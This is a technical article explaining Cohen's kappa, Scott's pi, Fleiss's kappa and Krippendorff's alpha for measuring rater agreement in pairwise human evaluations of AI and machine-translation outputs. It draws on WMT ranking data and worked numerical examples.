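# Cohen's kappa in human evaluation of AI outputs: estimating chance agreement and reading low values in pairwise ranking

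## What kappa measures and why evaluators use it

Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree when they sort the same items into the same categories. It takes the share of items on which they gave the same answer and corrects it for the agreement expected by chance. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 for two people and unordered categories, and *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews the many extensions that statisticians had added since. When people evaluating AI systems ask a rater which of two outputs is better, they use kappa to judge whether another rater would have said the same.

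### Comparing two outputs

A computer can't mark a translation, summary or business report against an answer key, as it can a multiple-choice test, because many different versions would be acceptable. NVIDIA gives this as the reason to use its tool for comparing models, saying that a person has to decide when there is no ground truth to score against.

The usual format is the pairwise comparison. A rater sees one input and two outputs from unnamed systems, then judges the first better, the second better, or the two tied. The best-known public example is Arena, a website where anyone can type a prompt, read the answers of two anonymous models and vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site names the models only after the vote and ranks them from the votes using the Bradley–Terry model, a method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. The possible verdicts vary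 by project. NVIDIA's raters can prefer an output strongly or mildly, call a tie, mark both outputs as bad, or skip the match.

Allowing ties can cause much of the disagreement between raters. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, a 2026 paper, describes a test in which six people compared 120 pairs of AI answers. The researchers excluded one person who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves, which slightly raises the remaining agreement figures. Among the other five, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a clear preference. When two people both picked a side, they agreed well, with kappas from 0.59 to 0.83.

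A single verdict doesn't show how another person would have judged the same pair. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* holds 128,287 Arena comparisons, each judged by the person who wrote the prompt, and the prompts almost never recur with another pair of models. Votes like these can rank models, but measuring agreement requires several people to judge the same pair. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had three experts grade each piece of AI work against a human professional's version, although one comparison took over an hour on average. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 independently judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports.

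Inter-rater agreement is agreement between different raters. Intra-rater agreement is a rater's agreement with their own earlier verdicts, which researchers measure by showing some items again after a delay. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) points out that this takes time and money, and that tired or careless raters can distort the second round. The check is still worth doing, since raters who contradict themselves can hardly agree reliably with anyone else.

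Raters can be consistent with their own earlier ratings and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, and saw some pairs a second time in reversed order. Every repeat rating fell within one point of the original. Between people, Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle ordered scales, was only 0.329 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.606 for similarity of form. "Within one point" is a lenient test on a five-point scale, so the raters may have been less consistent with themselves than that result suggests.

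### Why raw agreement misleads

Observed agreement, written P(A), is the share of items on which two raters gave the same verdict. Its weakness is that raters who ignore the items also agree quite often.

Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, showed that two people who choose at random between two equally common categories will match half the time, because whatever one picks, the other has an even chance of picking it too. With four such categories, they match a quarter of the time. With the three verdicts of a pairwise comparison, used equally often, they would match on a third of the pairs.

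Chance agreement rises sharply when one category is much more common than the other. Suppose both raters choose one of two categories 95% of the time without looking at the items. They will agree on the common category for 0.95 × 0.95 of the items and on the rare one for 0.05 × 0.05, a total of 90.5%. The University of York's *Assessing Agreement Using Cohen's Kappa* gives a medical example. A panel of doctors reviewed whether a set of caesarean sections had been appropriate, and pairs of doctors agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of the cases. If the doctors tended to call 80% of the operations appropriate, chance alone would give 68% agreement, and the pair at 60% would have done worse than guessing. The panel's report gave only the percentages of agreement, so readers could not tell whether the doctors agreed more often than chance.

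When one AI system is much stronger than the other, both raters prefer it nearly every time, so their agreement is high almost automatically. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their experts agreed most about the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell from a human's and less likely to win. Part of that agreement comes from real discernment and part from one side winning most of the time, and raw percent agreement does not separate the two.

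Their overall figure, 71%, also needs to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. It gives half credit when one expert calls a tie and the other picks a side, so two experts choosing among the three verdicts at random would score about 56%. The team considered kappa and similar statistics less directly applicable because its scores are ordered, with a tie halfway between a loss and a win. That is a weak reason to omit a correction for chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language technology, lists several measures that handle ordered scores, including Krippendorff's alpha.

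### Cohen's formula

Cohen's remedy was to estimate how often the raters would match by luck and to measure only what they achieved beyond that:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(E) is chance agreement, the share of items on which the raters would match if their verdicts were unrelated. The numerator is the agreement they reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance, since perfect agreement is 1. Kappa is therefore the fraction of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters reached.

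Suppose Ruth and Imran each compare the same 100 pairs of answers. Each pair has one answer from the old version of an AI system and one from the new version, and the raters have to pick one, with no ties.

| | Imran: new is better | Imran: old is better | Ruth's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth: new is better** | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| **Ruth: old is better** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Imran's total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

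They gave the same verdict on 65 + 15 = 80 pairs, so P(A) = 0.80.

For P(E), Cohen used each rater's own totals. Ruth chose the new version 80% of the time and Imran 70% of the time. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would choose the new version on 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 of the pairs, and both would choose the old one on 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. Adding these gives P(E) = 0.62. (Other methods pool the raters' totals or treat all categories as equally likely, and give a somewhat different P(E).) Then

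κ = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.18 / 0.38 ≈ 0.47

Ruth and Imran would be expected to agree 62 times by chance. They agreed 80 times, which is 18 more than chance, out of a possible 38.

Ruth and Imran could not have reached all 38 possible agreements beyond chance. Ruth chose the new version on 80 pairs and Imran on only 70, so they had to differ on at least ten pairs, and the highest kappa they could have reached was about 0.74. Cohen's denominator doesn't account for this limit, so raters who choose the new version at different rates can't reach a kappa of 1.

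### What the values mean

A kappa of 1 means that the raters agreed on every item. A kappa of 0 means that they agreed as often as chance predicts, which can happen even when their raw percentage agreement is high. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives a made-up example in which one observer says "no" to 80 of 100 cases and another says "no" to all of them. They agree on 80% of the cases, but their kappa is 0 because the second observer's answers carry no information about the cases. Another pair in the same example also agrees on 80%, but both observers say "yes" to some cases, often the same ones, and their kappa is 0.37.

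A kappa below 0 means the raters agreed less often than chance would predict, and the lowest possible value is −1. A value slightly below 0 can easily come from luck in a small sample. A strongly negative value suggests that the raters are using the categories in opposite ways, for example because one of them misread the form and entered every preference backwards. Kappa is smaller than the raw agreement unless the raters agree perfectly, so a kappa of 0.5 means they agreed on more than half the items.

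Two studies with the same raw agreement can have very different kappas, because P(E) depends on how evenly the raters used the categories. If Ruth and Imran had each split their votes 50–50 and still agreed on 80 pairs, P(E) would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60 instead of 0.47. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, give a more extreme example, with two tables in which the raters agree on 90 of 100 items. Kappa is 0.80 in the table where the two categories are equally common and −0.048 in the one where a single category takes 95% of the labels.

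Di Eugenio and Glass regarded this as a defect because they would have liked to say that the raters were in substantial agreement both times. But there is a case for kappa's result. In the lopsided table, each rater put five items in the rare category, with no items in common, so the data don't show that they could recognise that category. This matters if the study needed them to recognise it, which fixed scales that attach a word such as "moderate" to a range of kappas cannot take into account.

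Raw agreement and kappa are most useful when reported together, because readers can then calculate the chance agreement, P(E). The experts who judged the research reports agreed on 71.4% of verdicts, with an average kappa of 0.412, which implies a P(E) of about 0.51. Two equally common verdicts would give a P(E) of 0.50, so lopsided preferences did little to inflate the 71.4%.

Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, raised a deeper objection. P(E) is the agreement expected from raters who choose at random in their usual proportions, and real raters do not work that way. A kappa clearly above 0 is good evidence that the raters were not guessing, but beyond that it is hard to say what the difference between a kappa of 0.4 and one of 0.6 means. The objection has never been fully answered, and it is a reason to treat P(E) as a baseline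 for comparison rather than a count of lucky guesses.

### From psychiatry to computational linguistics

Kappa had an extensive history in psychiatric diagnosis by the time Uebersax wrote. Content analysts, who code texts into categories for social research, had also adopted chance-corrected measures. Computational linguists adopted them later, mainly through Carletta's work.

Carletta examined four studies in which people had marked up conversations, for example by deciding where one topic ended and the next began. Each study measured reliability differently, so the results could not be compared, and none of the measures accounted for chance agreement. One scored each person against the majority opinion, which guarantees at least 50% agreement when there are two categories, even if people label at random. She proposed that the field adopt kappa, already used in content analysis, as a common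 standard. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, called her proposals "enormously influential", and in 2021 the Association for Computational Linguistics gave her its 25-year Test-of-Time Award.

The literature uses the name kappa for more than one coefficient. As Artstein and Poesio point out, the one Carletta recommended estimates chance agreement from all the raters' labels together, whereas Cohen's uses each rater's own labels. Readers therefore often need to check which method produced a published value.

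### Agreement and correctness

Kappa measures agreement between raters, not whether their judgments are correct. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two witnesses whose accounts match but are wrong because they share a prejudice. In AI evaluations, raters might share a preference for longer answers. Two raters who always chose the longer answer would have a kappa of 1 even if the shorter answers were more accurate, provided the longer answer did not always appear in the same position. Hiding model names only partly protects against shared preferences. Patwardhan and colleagues warned that their experts might still have recognised some models by their style, such as the frequent em dashes in OpenAI's outputs.

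Raters can also be right most of the time and still have a low kappa. Uebersax calculated what happens when two diagnosticians each classify 80% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently. If half the patients have the disorder, their kappa is 0.36. If one patient in ten has it, their kappa falls to 0.17, although they are just as accurate. Someone relying on kappa alone might therefore reject a useful procedure.

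Unlike the cases Uebersax's diagnosticians judged, many comparisons of AI outputs may have no right answer. James notes that low agreement can reflect real ambiguity in the material or legitimate differences of interpretation. This applies to the research-report experts, whose agreement was 0.503 on questions of law and regulation and 0.348 on the arts, where two careful readers can prefer different reports without either being wrong.

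## Turning rankings into pairwise labels and counting agreement

Much of the published data on how far people agree when they compare AI outputs comes from WMT, a yearly machine translation workshop that became a conference in 2016. In its shared tasks, many teams translate the same test sentences with their own systems, and people judge the results. For years, the judges ranked five translations at a time. Raters now mark the errors in each translation instead, and *Beyond Prompts* (2026) names two methods for this, MQM and ESA, as the standards in WMT's campaigns. The older rankings are still the best place to learn how to count agreement, because the organisers published their method along with several revisions that changed the measured agreement.

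### The five-way ranking

*Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) describes how raters ranked machine translations. A rater saw a source sentence, a human reference translation, and up to five machine translations in random order, without the names of the systems. The rater ranked each machine translation from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and could give ties. Raters could skip a sentence only as a last resort, for example if the translations were in the wrong language.

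The competing teams did the judging. Each was asked for 100 tasks per main system it had entered, with three rankings in each task, and the organisers collected 32,499 rankings in 2016. Most translation directions had more than five systems, and English to Czech had 20. Nobody could carefully rank 20 translations of one sentence, so the software picked five systems at random for each ranking, and the organisers relied on the number of rankings to even out the effects of random selection.

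### From five ranks to ten comparisons

The organisers did not treat the ranks as scores. For each pair of translations in a ranking, they recorded only which had the better rank, or that the two were tied. A ranking of n translations contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five translations give ten pairwise comparisons. Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, prints a real ranking from the 2010 German-to-English task:

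| System | Rank | Comparisons with the systems listed below it |
|---|---|---|
| JHU | 1 | better than BBN-COMBO, RWTH, RWTH-COMBO and CMU |
| BBN-COMBO | 2 | better than RWTH, RWTH-COMBO and CMU |
| RWTH | 3 | tied with RWTH-COMBO, better than CMU |
| RWTH-COMBO | 3 | better than CMU |
| CMU | 4 | |

The result is nine preferences and one tie. These labels leave out the size of the differences. JHU finished one rank ahead of BBN-COMBO and three ahead of CMU, but both comparisons are labelled "JHU better". If the rater had given CMU a 5 instead of a 4, all ten labels would have been the same.

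Discarding the ranks loses less information than it may seem, because a rank depends on the other translations on the screen. A translation ranked third among good ones may be better than one ranked first among bad ones. The drawback is that pairwise labels give slight and obvious preferences equal weight, so a disagreement about two translations the raters could barely tell apart counts as much as any other.

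### Counting matches between two raters

Random selection seldom gives two people the same sentence and the same systems, so the organisers had to plan for repeats. *Findings of the 2010 Joint Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2010) describes batches of 20 screens for each rater. In each batch, nine screens drew their sentences from a pool of only 60, so other raters were likely to see them too, and nine drew from a pool of 1,000. The other two repeated earlier screens from the same batch, with the same systems, to test whether the rater was consistent.

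To find the observed agreement, P(A), the organisers took every pair of translations that two or more raters had judged and checked whether the verdicts matched exactly. A tie from one rater and a preference from another counted as a full disagreement, whereas *GDPval* gave this half credit.

Suppose a second rater had ranked the five German-to-English translations: BBN-COMBO 1, JHU 2, RWTH 3, RWTH-COMBO 4, CMU 5. The two raters gave the same rank to only one system, RWTH, but they gave the same verdict on eight of the ten pairs, so P(A) is 0.80. They differed only on JHU against BBN-COMBO and on RWTH against RWTH-COMBO. Comparing verdicts instead of ranks avoids penalizing raters for using the scale differently.

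Two screens with the same sentence may not show the same five systems. If they share three systems, they yield three repeated comparisons, and if they share two, only one. An agreement figure can therefore be based on far fewer comparisons than the total collected. WMT's 2016 data contain 9,684 comparisons for Turkish to English, but only 630 cases where different raters' verdicts could be compared. The raters agreed in 349 of them, which gives a P(A) of 0.554.

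### When more than two people judge the same pair

With several raters, the usual method is to compare every rater with every other. An item judged by m raters gives m(m − 1)/2 pairs. If two of three raters prefer the first translation and the third calls a tie, one of the three pairs agrees. If five raters split four to one, six of the ten pairs agree, so agreement on that item is 0.60, although 80% of the raters voted the same way.

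Pooling the pairs of raters from all items gives more weight to items that more people judged. Suppose five people judge one comparison and all agree, and two people judge each of five other comparisons and agree on two of them. Pooling the pairs gives 10 + 2 = 12 agreements out of 15, or 0.80, while averaging the six items equally gives 0.50. The two methods give the same answer when every item has the same number of raters. Otherwise, a study needs to state which one it used.

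Some studies instead report how often all the raters agreed, which is a much stricter measure. In *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011), six people compared two English-to-Czech systems on 63 sentences, using four possible labels: one system better, the other better, both fine, or both wrong. Two of the six were the systems' main authors, working blind, and they chose the same label for 35 sentences (56%). All six chose the same label for only 24%. Each additional rater makes unanimous agreement less likely, so these figures are not comparable between studies with different numbers of raters.

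### Ten comparisons are not ten separate judgments

The ten comparisons from one ranking depend on one another. If a rater puts JHU above BBN-COMBO and BBN-COMBO above RWTH, JHU must also be above RWTH. Ten separate three-way verdicts could combine in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways, but five translations can be ranked in only 541 ways, even with ties allowed. A second rater who strongly dislikes one translation can change four of the ten verdicts through that one judgment.

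*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) uses each item in at most one pair to obtain comparisons that are independent under a standard model of how people rank things. A ranking of five translations then yields two comparisons. Screens are not fully independent either because, as Lopez points out, raters saw consecutive sentences from the same document, and some systems probably do systematically better or worse on particular documents.

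Using all ten comparisons makes P(A) look more precise than it is, though it does not raise or lower P(A) on average. If two raters rank the same 100 sets of five translations, they share 1,000 comparisons, and a margin of error that treats these as 1,000 independent observations will be too narrow. It is safer to treat each whole ranking as the unit.

The dependence between pairs is a bigger problem when researchers use the comparisons to work out which systems are best. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, showed that treating the pairs as independent can give inconsistent estimates, which may not approach the right answer however much data there is. They correct for this by weighting the pairs unequally.

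### Identical outputs

Translation systems often share underlying software, and several may produce identical translations of short or easy sentences. In the early campaigns, the same translation could appear twice on one screen, and raters did not always notice. In the 2010 data, Bojar and colleagues found a short English sentence that two systems had translated into identical Czech. The same rater gave the two copies a 2 and a 5 in one ranking and a 5 and a 4 in another, reversing the preference.

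From 2015 the software merged matching translations before raters saw them. The rater ranked the merged translation once, and the organisers gave that rank to every system that had produced it. In *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015), translations counted as the same if they differed only in capital letters, punctuation or spacing. In 2016 the organisers ignored only differences in spacing, because punctuation is part of a good translation.

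Merging identical translations saves a lot of work. In 2016, raters made 302,480 comparisons between distinct translations, which yielded 569,287 comparisons between systems. The larger set is misleading for measuring agreement, though. Suppose systems A and F produce the same translation, and two raters each rank it alongside three others. Each rater makes six comparisons. If they agree on four, including two of the three that involve the shared translation, their P(A) is 4/6, or 0.67.

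Counting A and F separately turns the six comparisons into ten. The three that involve their shared translation now count twice, giving four agreements out of six, and the other three still have two agreements. The tenth is a tie between A and F, which counts as an agreement although neither rater compared them. P(A) rises from 4 out of 6 to 7 out of 10 without any new judgment, and the increase is larger when more outputs are identical.

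For this reason, the organisers counted agreement in both years on the merged translations, as the raters had seen them, and used the larger set only to rank the systems. Merging still affects comparisons between years, because P(A) could include raters' own judgments of identical translations only before 2015. Some of those judgments were ties, and others were slips like the one above.

### Hidden reference translations

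Until 2011 the organisers also included the human reference translation among the five candidates to check the raters, since someone clicking at random would not consistently rank it highly. But this gave careful raters some very easy comparisons. In the 2010 data, the reference won or tied 96% of its comparisons on average. The same screen showed a reference translation at the top, so an attentive rater could probably recognise the copy.

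Easy comparisons raise agreement. Combining the figures from the 2010 organisers with the reanalysis by Bojar and colleagues shows by how much:

| WMT10, agreement between raters | With references | Without references |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.658 | 0.626 |
| Kappa, if the three verdicts are equally likely by chance | 0.487 | 0.439 |
| Scott's pi, which estimates chance from the pooled verdicts | 0.454 | 0.403 |

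Leaving out the reference makes a surprisingly large difference, given that it was only one candidate among many. If a task has k candidates, including the reference, and the software picks among them at random, the reference is in 2/k of all comparisons, or about 11% for the 2010 tasks. Including those comparisons raises P(A) from 0.626 to 0.658, so the raters must have agreed on roughly 92% of them, against 63% of the rest.

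The same arithmetic explains why the effect varies so much between tasks. In *Findings of the 2011 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues (2011) reported agreement with and without comparisons that included the reference, and called the level on those comparisons "artificially high". Leaving out the references lowered kappa from 0.375 to 0.320 for ordinary translation systems between European languages, and from 0.505 to 0.389 for systems that combined the outputs of others. The system-combination tasks had only two to eight entrants, so a far larger share of their comparisons included the reference. With two entrants, it was two out of every three.

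The 2011 report gives the 2010 kappa without references as 0.409, while Bojar and colleagues give 0.403. P(A) is 0.626 in both calculations, but the organisers recalculated chance agreement after removing the references, and Bojar and colleagues kept the value from the full data. When researchers leave out part of the data, they should calculate both observed and chance agreement from what remains.

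In 2012 the organisers dropped references from the comparisons. *Findings of the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2012) gives fairness to the systems as the reason, because a system that happened to be compared with the reference often would lose more often. The change also made kappa a better measure of agreement about the systems, which the evaluation was meant to compare, since professional translators were already known to beat the machines of the time.

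Without a hidden reference, organisers need another way to catch careless raters, and the method they choose can also affect P(A). In 2012 they opened the work to paid online workers and dropped those who did badly on control questions. These questions came from earlier rankings on which the system developers had agreed closely, so the workers who stayed tended to share the developers' view. In 2010 the organisers had measured how often each rater agreed with the others. Seven raters scored below 0.33, about the level expected from random clicking. The organisers discarded the data from the three who had no apparent link to a competing team and kept the other four. Removing people because they disagree is bound to raise agreement among the rest, though the data discarded in 2010 came to less than 5% of the total.

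## Choosing how to estimate chance agreement

Organisers can calculate P(A) from the raters' verdicts, but they have to estimate P(E) using a model of what two raters would do if their verdicts were unrelated. Statisticians have proposed several such models.

The choice matters most when raters often disagree. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

κ = 1 − (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(E))

which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If raters agree on 95% of items, raising P(E) from a third to a half lowers kappa only from 0.925 to 0.90. If they agree on 55%, as people ranking translations often do, the same change lowers it from 0.33 to 0.10.

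### Three estimates for two raters

The simplest estimate treats all categories as equally likely. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed it in 1954, and statisticians call their coefficient S. With k categories,

P(E) = 1/k

For the three verdicts of a pairwise comparison, P(E) is 1/3.

S depends on how many options raters are given, including options they never use. Suppose raters choose among three options and agree on 55% of comparisons, which gives an S of 0.33. If the organisers add a fourth option, "both bad", and nobody picks it, P(E) falls from 1/3 to 1/4 and S rises to 0.40, although every verdict is the same. William Scott raised this objection in 1955, and Artstein and Poesio repeat it as a reason to avoid S.

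Scott's own coefficient, pi (π), takes the frequency of each category from the verdicts. It pools the two raters' verdicts and uses p(c), the share that fall in category c:

P(E) = Σ p(c)²

The sum runs over all categories. Scott assumed that two people judging by chance would choose categories in the same proportions as each other, and that their pooled verdicts are the best estimate of those proportions.

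Cohen assumed instead that each rater has habits of their own, so his formula multiplies their separate shares:

P(E) = Σ p₁(c) × p₂(c)

Ruth and Imran, the two raters in the earlier example, agreed on 80 of 100 comparisons. Ruth chose the new version of the system 80 times and Imran chose it 70 times, so the new version received 75% of the pooled verdicts.

| Coefficient | P(E) | Value |
|---|---|---|
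| S | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Scott's pi | 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 | 0.467 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.62 | 0.474 |

Pi is never higher than S or Cohen's kappa on the same data. It equals S when the pooled verdicts are spread evenly over the categories, and it equals Cohen's kappa when the two raters use each category as often as each other. Cohen's kappa can be higher or lower than S.

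### Three or more raters

Joseph Fleiss extended Scott's method to larger groups in 1971. He measured agreement over pairs of raters, as in the previous section, and calculated P(E) by squaring each category's share of all verdicts and adding the squares. This gives the probability that two randomly chosen raters would agree by chance.

Fleiss called his coefficient kappa, which has confused people because with two raters it gives Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. For Ruth and Imran it is 0.467. A true extension of Cohen's kappa, which keeps each rater's own shares, was published in 1982, but far fewer people use it. The kappa that Carletta recommended to computational linguists, from a textbook by Siegel and Castellan, is Fleiss's.

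Current guides still teach Cohen's kappa and Fleiss's kappa as the same statistic for different numbers of raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, recommends Cohen's for two raters and Fleiss's for more. Its formulas are correct, but a team that follows this advice changes how it estimates chance agreement when it adds a third rater. Part of any change in the reported kappa may then come from the formula.

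Fleiss's method also works when raters can't call a tie. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), pairs of raters choosing between two options agreed 72.1% of the time, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.421. These figures imply a P(E) of about 0.52, which a pooled split of roughly 60–40 would produce. With P(E) fixed at one half, kappa would be 0.442.

Krippendorff's alpha uses the same pooled verdicts but adds a correction for small samples. Its P(E) is the probability that two verdicts match when the first is drawn at random from the pool and the second from those that remain. For Ruth and Imran, this lowers P(E) from 0.625 to 0.623 and gives an alpha of 0.469. The correction hardly matters for 200 verdicts, and it shrinks as the number grows. Alpha's practical advantage is that it handles missing verdicts, which occur whenever some comparisons have more raters than others.

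### How far pooled and separate estimates diverge

For two raters, the gap between Scott's P(E) and Cohen's is a quarter of the sum of the squared differences between the shares of items they put in each category. Ruth and Imran's shares differed by 0.10 in each of two categories, so the gap is (0.01 + 0.01)/4 = 0.005. Because the formula squares the differences, the gap is very small when the raters' shares differ only modestly.

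In pairwise comparisons, raters are likely to differ most in how often they call a tie. Suppose one rater calls ties on 40% of comparisons and another on 5%, and both split their other verdicts evenly between the two outputs. Cohen's P(E) is then 0.305 and Scott's is 0.351. If the raters agree on 55% of comparisons, Cohen's kappa is 0.35 and Scott's pi is 0.31.

Even a small gap between Cohen's kappa and the pooled version can move a result across a fixed threshold. Di Eugenio and Glass describe two people labelling 150 uses of the word "Okay" in dialogue as either accepting a proposal or acknowledging it. In all 25 of their disagreements, the same person chose acceptance. Cohen's kappa was 0.672, just above the 0.67 that many computational linguists required, and the pooled version was 0.663, just below it.

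In the paper's most extreme example, two people agree on 65 of 100 items, with one choosing "accept" 75 times and the other only 40 times. The paper gives Cohen's kappa as 0.418 and the pooled version as 0.27, but these are arithmetic errors. The counts in its table give 0.36 and 0.28. The corrected gap is about half as large as the published one, but still large enough to matter.

The example also shows that, with P(A) fixed, Cohen's kappa rises as the raters' overall habits move further apart, because raters with different habits are less likely to match by chance. Di Eugenio and Glass call this odd property the bias problem.

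Artstein and Poesio defend Cohen's kappa with the example of an investor who consults two stock analysts, an optimist who tends to recommend buying and a pessimist who tends to recommend selling. The two will often disagree, so a different pair might well give other advice. But when both say "buy", the investor can be more confident than if two optimists had said it. Cohen's kappa reflects this. Pi counts the difference in temperament as ordinary disagreement, because it measures whether another person following the same instructions would reach the same verdict.

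### Why Cohen's kappa doesn't suit a crowd

Cohen designed kappa for two raters who both judge every item. Human evaluation of AI outputs often uses many raters who each judge a few items. In the 2012 translation campaign, Callison-Burch and colleagues had 229 raters, and only 91 of them worked for more than an hour. Two raters from such a group may have judged only a few of the same comparisons, or none.

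Cohen's method fails when two raters have judged too few of the same comparisons to show how often each tends to choose each category. Suppose they have only one comparison in common. If both prefer the first translation, each has chosen that category 100% of the time, so P(E) is 1 and kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. If they disagree, P(E) is 0 and kappa is 0.

Estimating how often each rater chooses each label from everything they judged is better, but raters see different sentences and different systems. Someone who receives many pairs of nearly identical translations will call more ties than someone who receives pairs that are easy to tell apart, even if both apply the same standard. Cohen's formula would treat that difference as a difference between the raters.

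Pooling avoids both problems. Di Eugenio and Glass prefer Cohen's kappa when the same few people label all the data, but they accept that a pooled estimate is appropriate when different people label different items. Pooling also has an advantage unrelated to sample size. Most comparisons in a large evaluation get a single verdict, from whichever rater the software assigned, so the organisers need to know how far any two raters in the group would agree, which pooled coefficients are designed to measure.

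The gap between Fleiss's P(E) and the version with separate shares for each rater shrinks as the number of raters grows. It equals the variance of the raters' shares, summed over the categories and divided by the number of raters minus one. In a study with 18 raters, Artstein and Poesio compared alpha with a variant using individual shares, and the two never differed beyond the third decimal place.

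Experts still disagree about how many coefficients to report. Di Eugenio and Glass suggest reporting three: Cohen's kappa, the pooled version and 2P(A) − 1, which is S for two categories. Artstein and Poesio recommend choosing one coefficient to suit the study's purpose. Artstein and Poesio's advice is better for a crowd of raters, because Cohen's kappa would describe specific pairs of people who are unlikely to be paired again. If a study also publishes P(A) and the share of each verdict, readers can calculate S and the pooled coefficient.

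### How WMT changed its estimate

Until 2010 the WMT organisers set P(E) at 1/3 and called the result "the kappa coefficient". In 2011 Bojar and colleagues pointed out that this coefficient was S, and argued that assuming equal probabilities was wrong for the task.

They began with a rater who clicks at random. WMT's raters gave each translation a rank from 1 to 5. Two ranks chosen at random can combine in 25 ways, of which five are ties, so a random clicker would tie two translations a fifth of the time and prefer each one two fifths of the time. Then

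P(E) = (1/5)² + (2/5)² + (2/5)² = 0.36

They went on to argue for dropping the random clicker altogether and using the real frequencies, as Scott had done. In the 2010 data, 16.8% of comparisons were ties, and if the rest divide evenly between the two directions,

P(E) = 0.168² + 0.416² + 0.416² = 0.374

This accounts for the gap between 0.487 and 0.454 in the 2010 figures given earlier. Bojar and colleagues called the difference rather small but said it would matter when comparing tasks with different chance terms or testing a kappa against a threshold.

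The organisers adopted the new method in their 2011 report, published at the same workshop as the critique. They calculated chance terms from the data, such as 0.362 for ordinary translation systems between European languages. They also recalculated the 2010 result with the new method and gave the same 0.36 for a random clicker in a footnote. The change is easy to date a year late because the 2012 report by Callison-Burch and colleagues repeats, almost word for word, the 2011 passage describing the calculation as a departure from previous years.

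The kappa of 0.487 published in 2010 and the 0.375 published for those systems in 2011 are therefore different coefficients. The change of formula accounts for 0.033 of the 0.112 drop.

The WMT organisers cited Cohen's 1960 paper for their coefficient in 2011, 2012 and 2016, but they calculated chance agreement, P(E), differently. They squared a single probability for each verdict, whereas Cohen multiplied the two raters' separate shares of that verdict. The coefficient WMT called Cohen's kappa is therefore a pooled one, close to Scott's pi.

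### The tie-rate formula

The organisers needed only one number from the data to calculate P(E): the tie rate, t, which is the share of all comparisons that raters marked as ties. The remaining 1 − t are preferences. Which of two systems a researcher calls A and which B is arbitrary, so the formula gives each direction half of the preferences, (1 − t)/2. Squaring the three probabilities and adding them gives

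P(E) = t² + 2 × ((1 − t)/2)² = t² + (1 − t)²/2

The organisers released their data and agreement scripts for 2016, including the number of ties and comparisons for each translation direction, so anyone can check the formula. Here are three of the twelve directions:

| Direction | Ties | Comparisons | Tie rate | P(E) from the formula | Published P(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 9,836 | 43,991 | 0.224 | 0.351 | 0.351 |
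| German to English | 1,182 | 12,926 | 0.091 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| English to Turkish | 3,540 | 10,095 | 0.351 | 0.334 | 0.334 |

The formula also reproduces the other nine values to three decimal places. For Czech to English, raters agreed on 9,370 of 18,389 repeated comparisons, so P(A) is 0.510 and kappa is (0.510 − 0.351) / (1 − 0.351) ≈ 0.244.

Another way to write the formula makes its shape clear:

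P(E) = 1/3 + (3/2)(t − 1/3)²

The squared term can't be negative, so P(E) is never below 1/3, and it equals 1/3 only when exactly a third of the verdicts are ties. With no ties, it is 1/2. WMT's old assumption of 1/3 was therefore the lowest possible value, and switching to actual tie rates could only lower the published kappas or leave them unchanged.

The tie rate can have a large effect on kappa. The next table shows raters who agree on 55% of comparisons in every case:

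| Tie rate | P(E) | Kappa when P(A) = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.415 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.360 | 0.30 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.28 |

The table holds P(A) at 0.55 to isolate the effect of the chance term. If the organisers removed the tie button, P(A) would change, because raters who had both chosen a tie would have to pick a side, and raters who had split between a tie and a preference might now agree.

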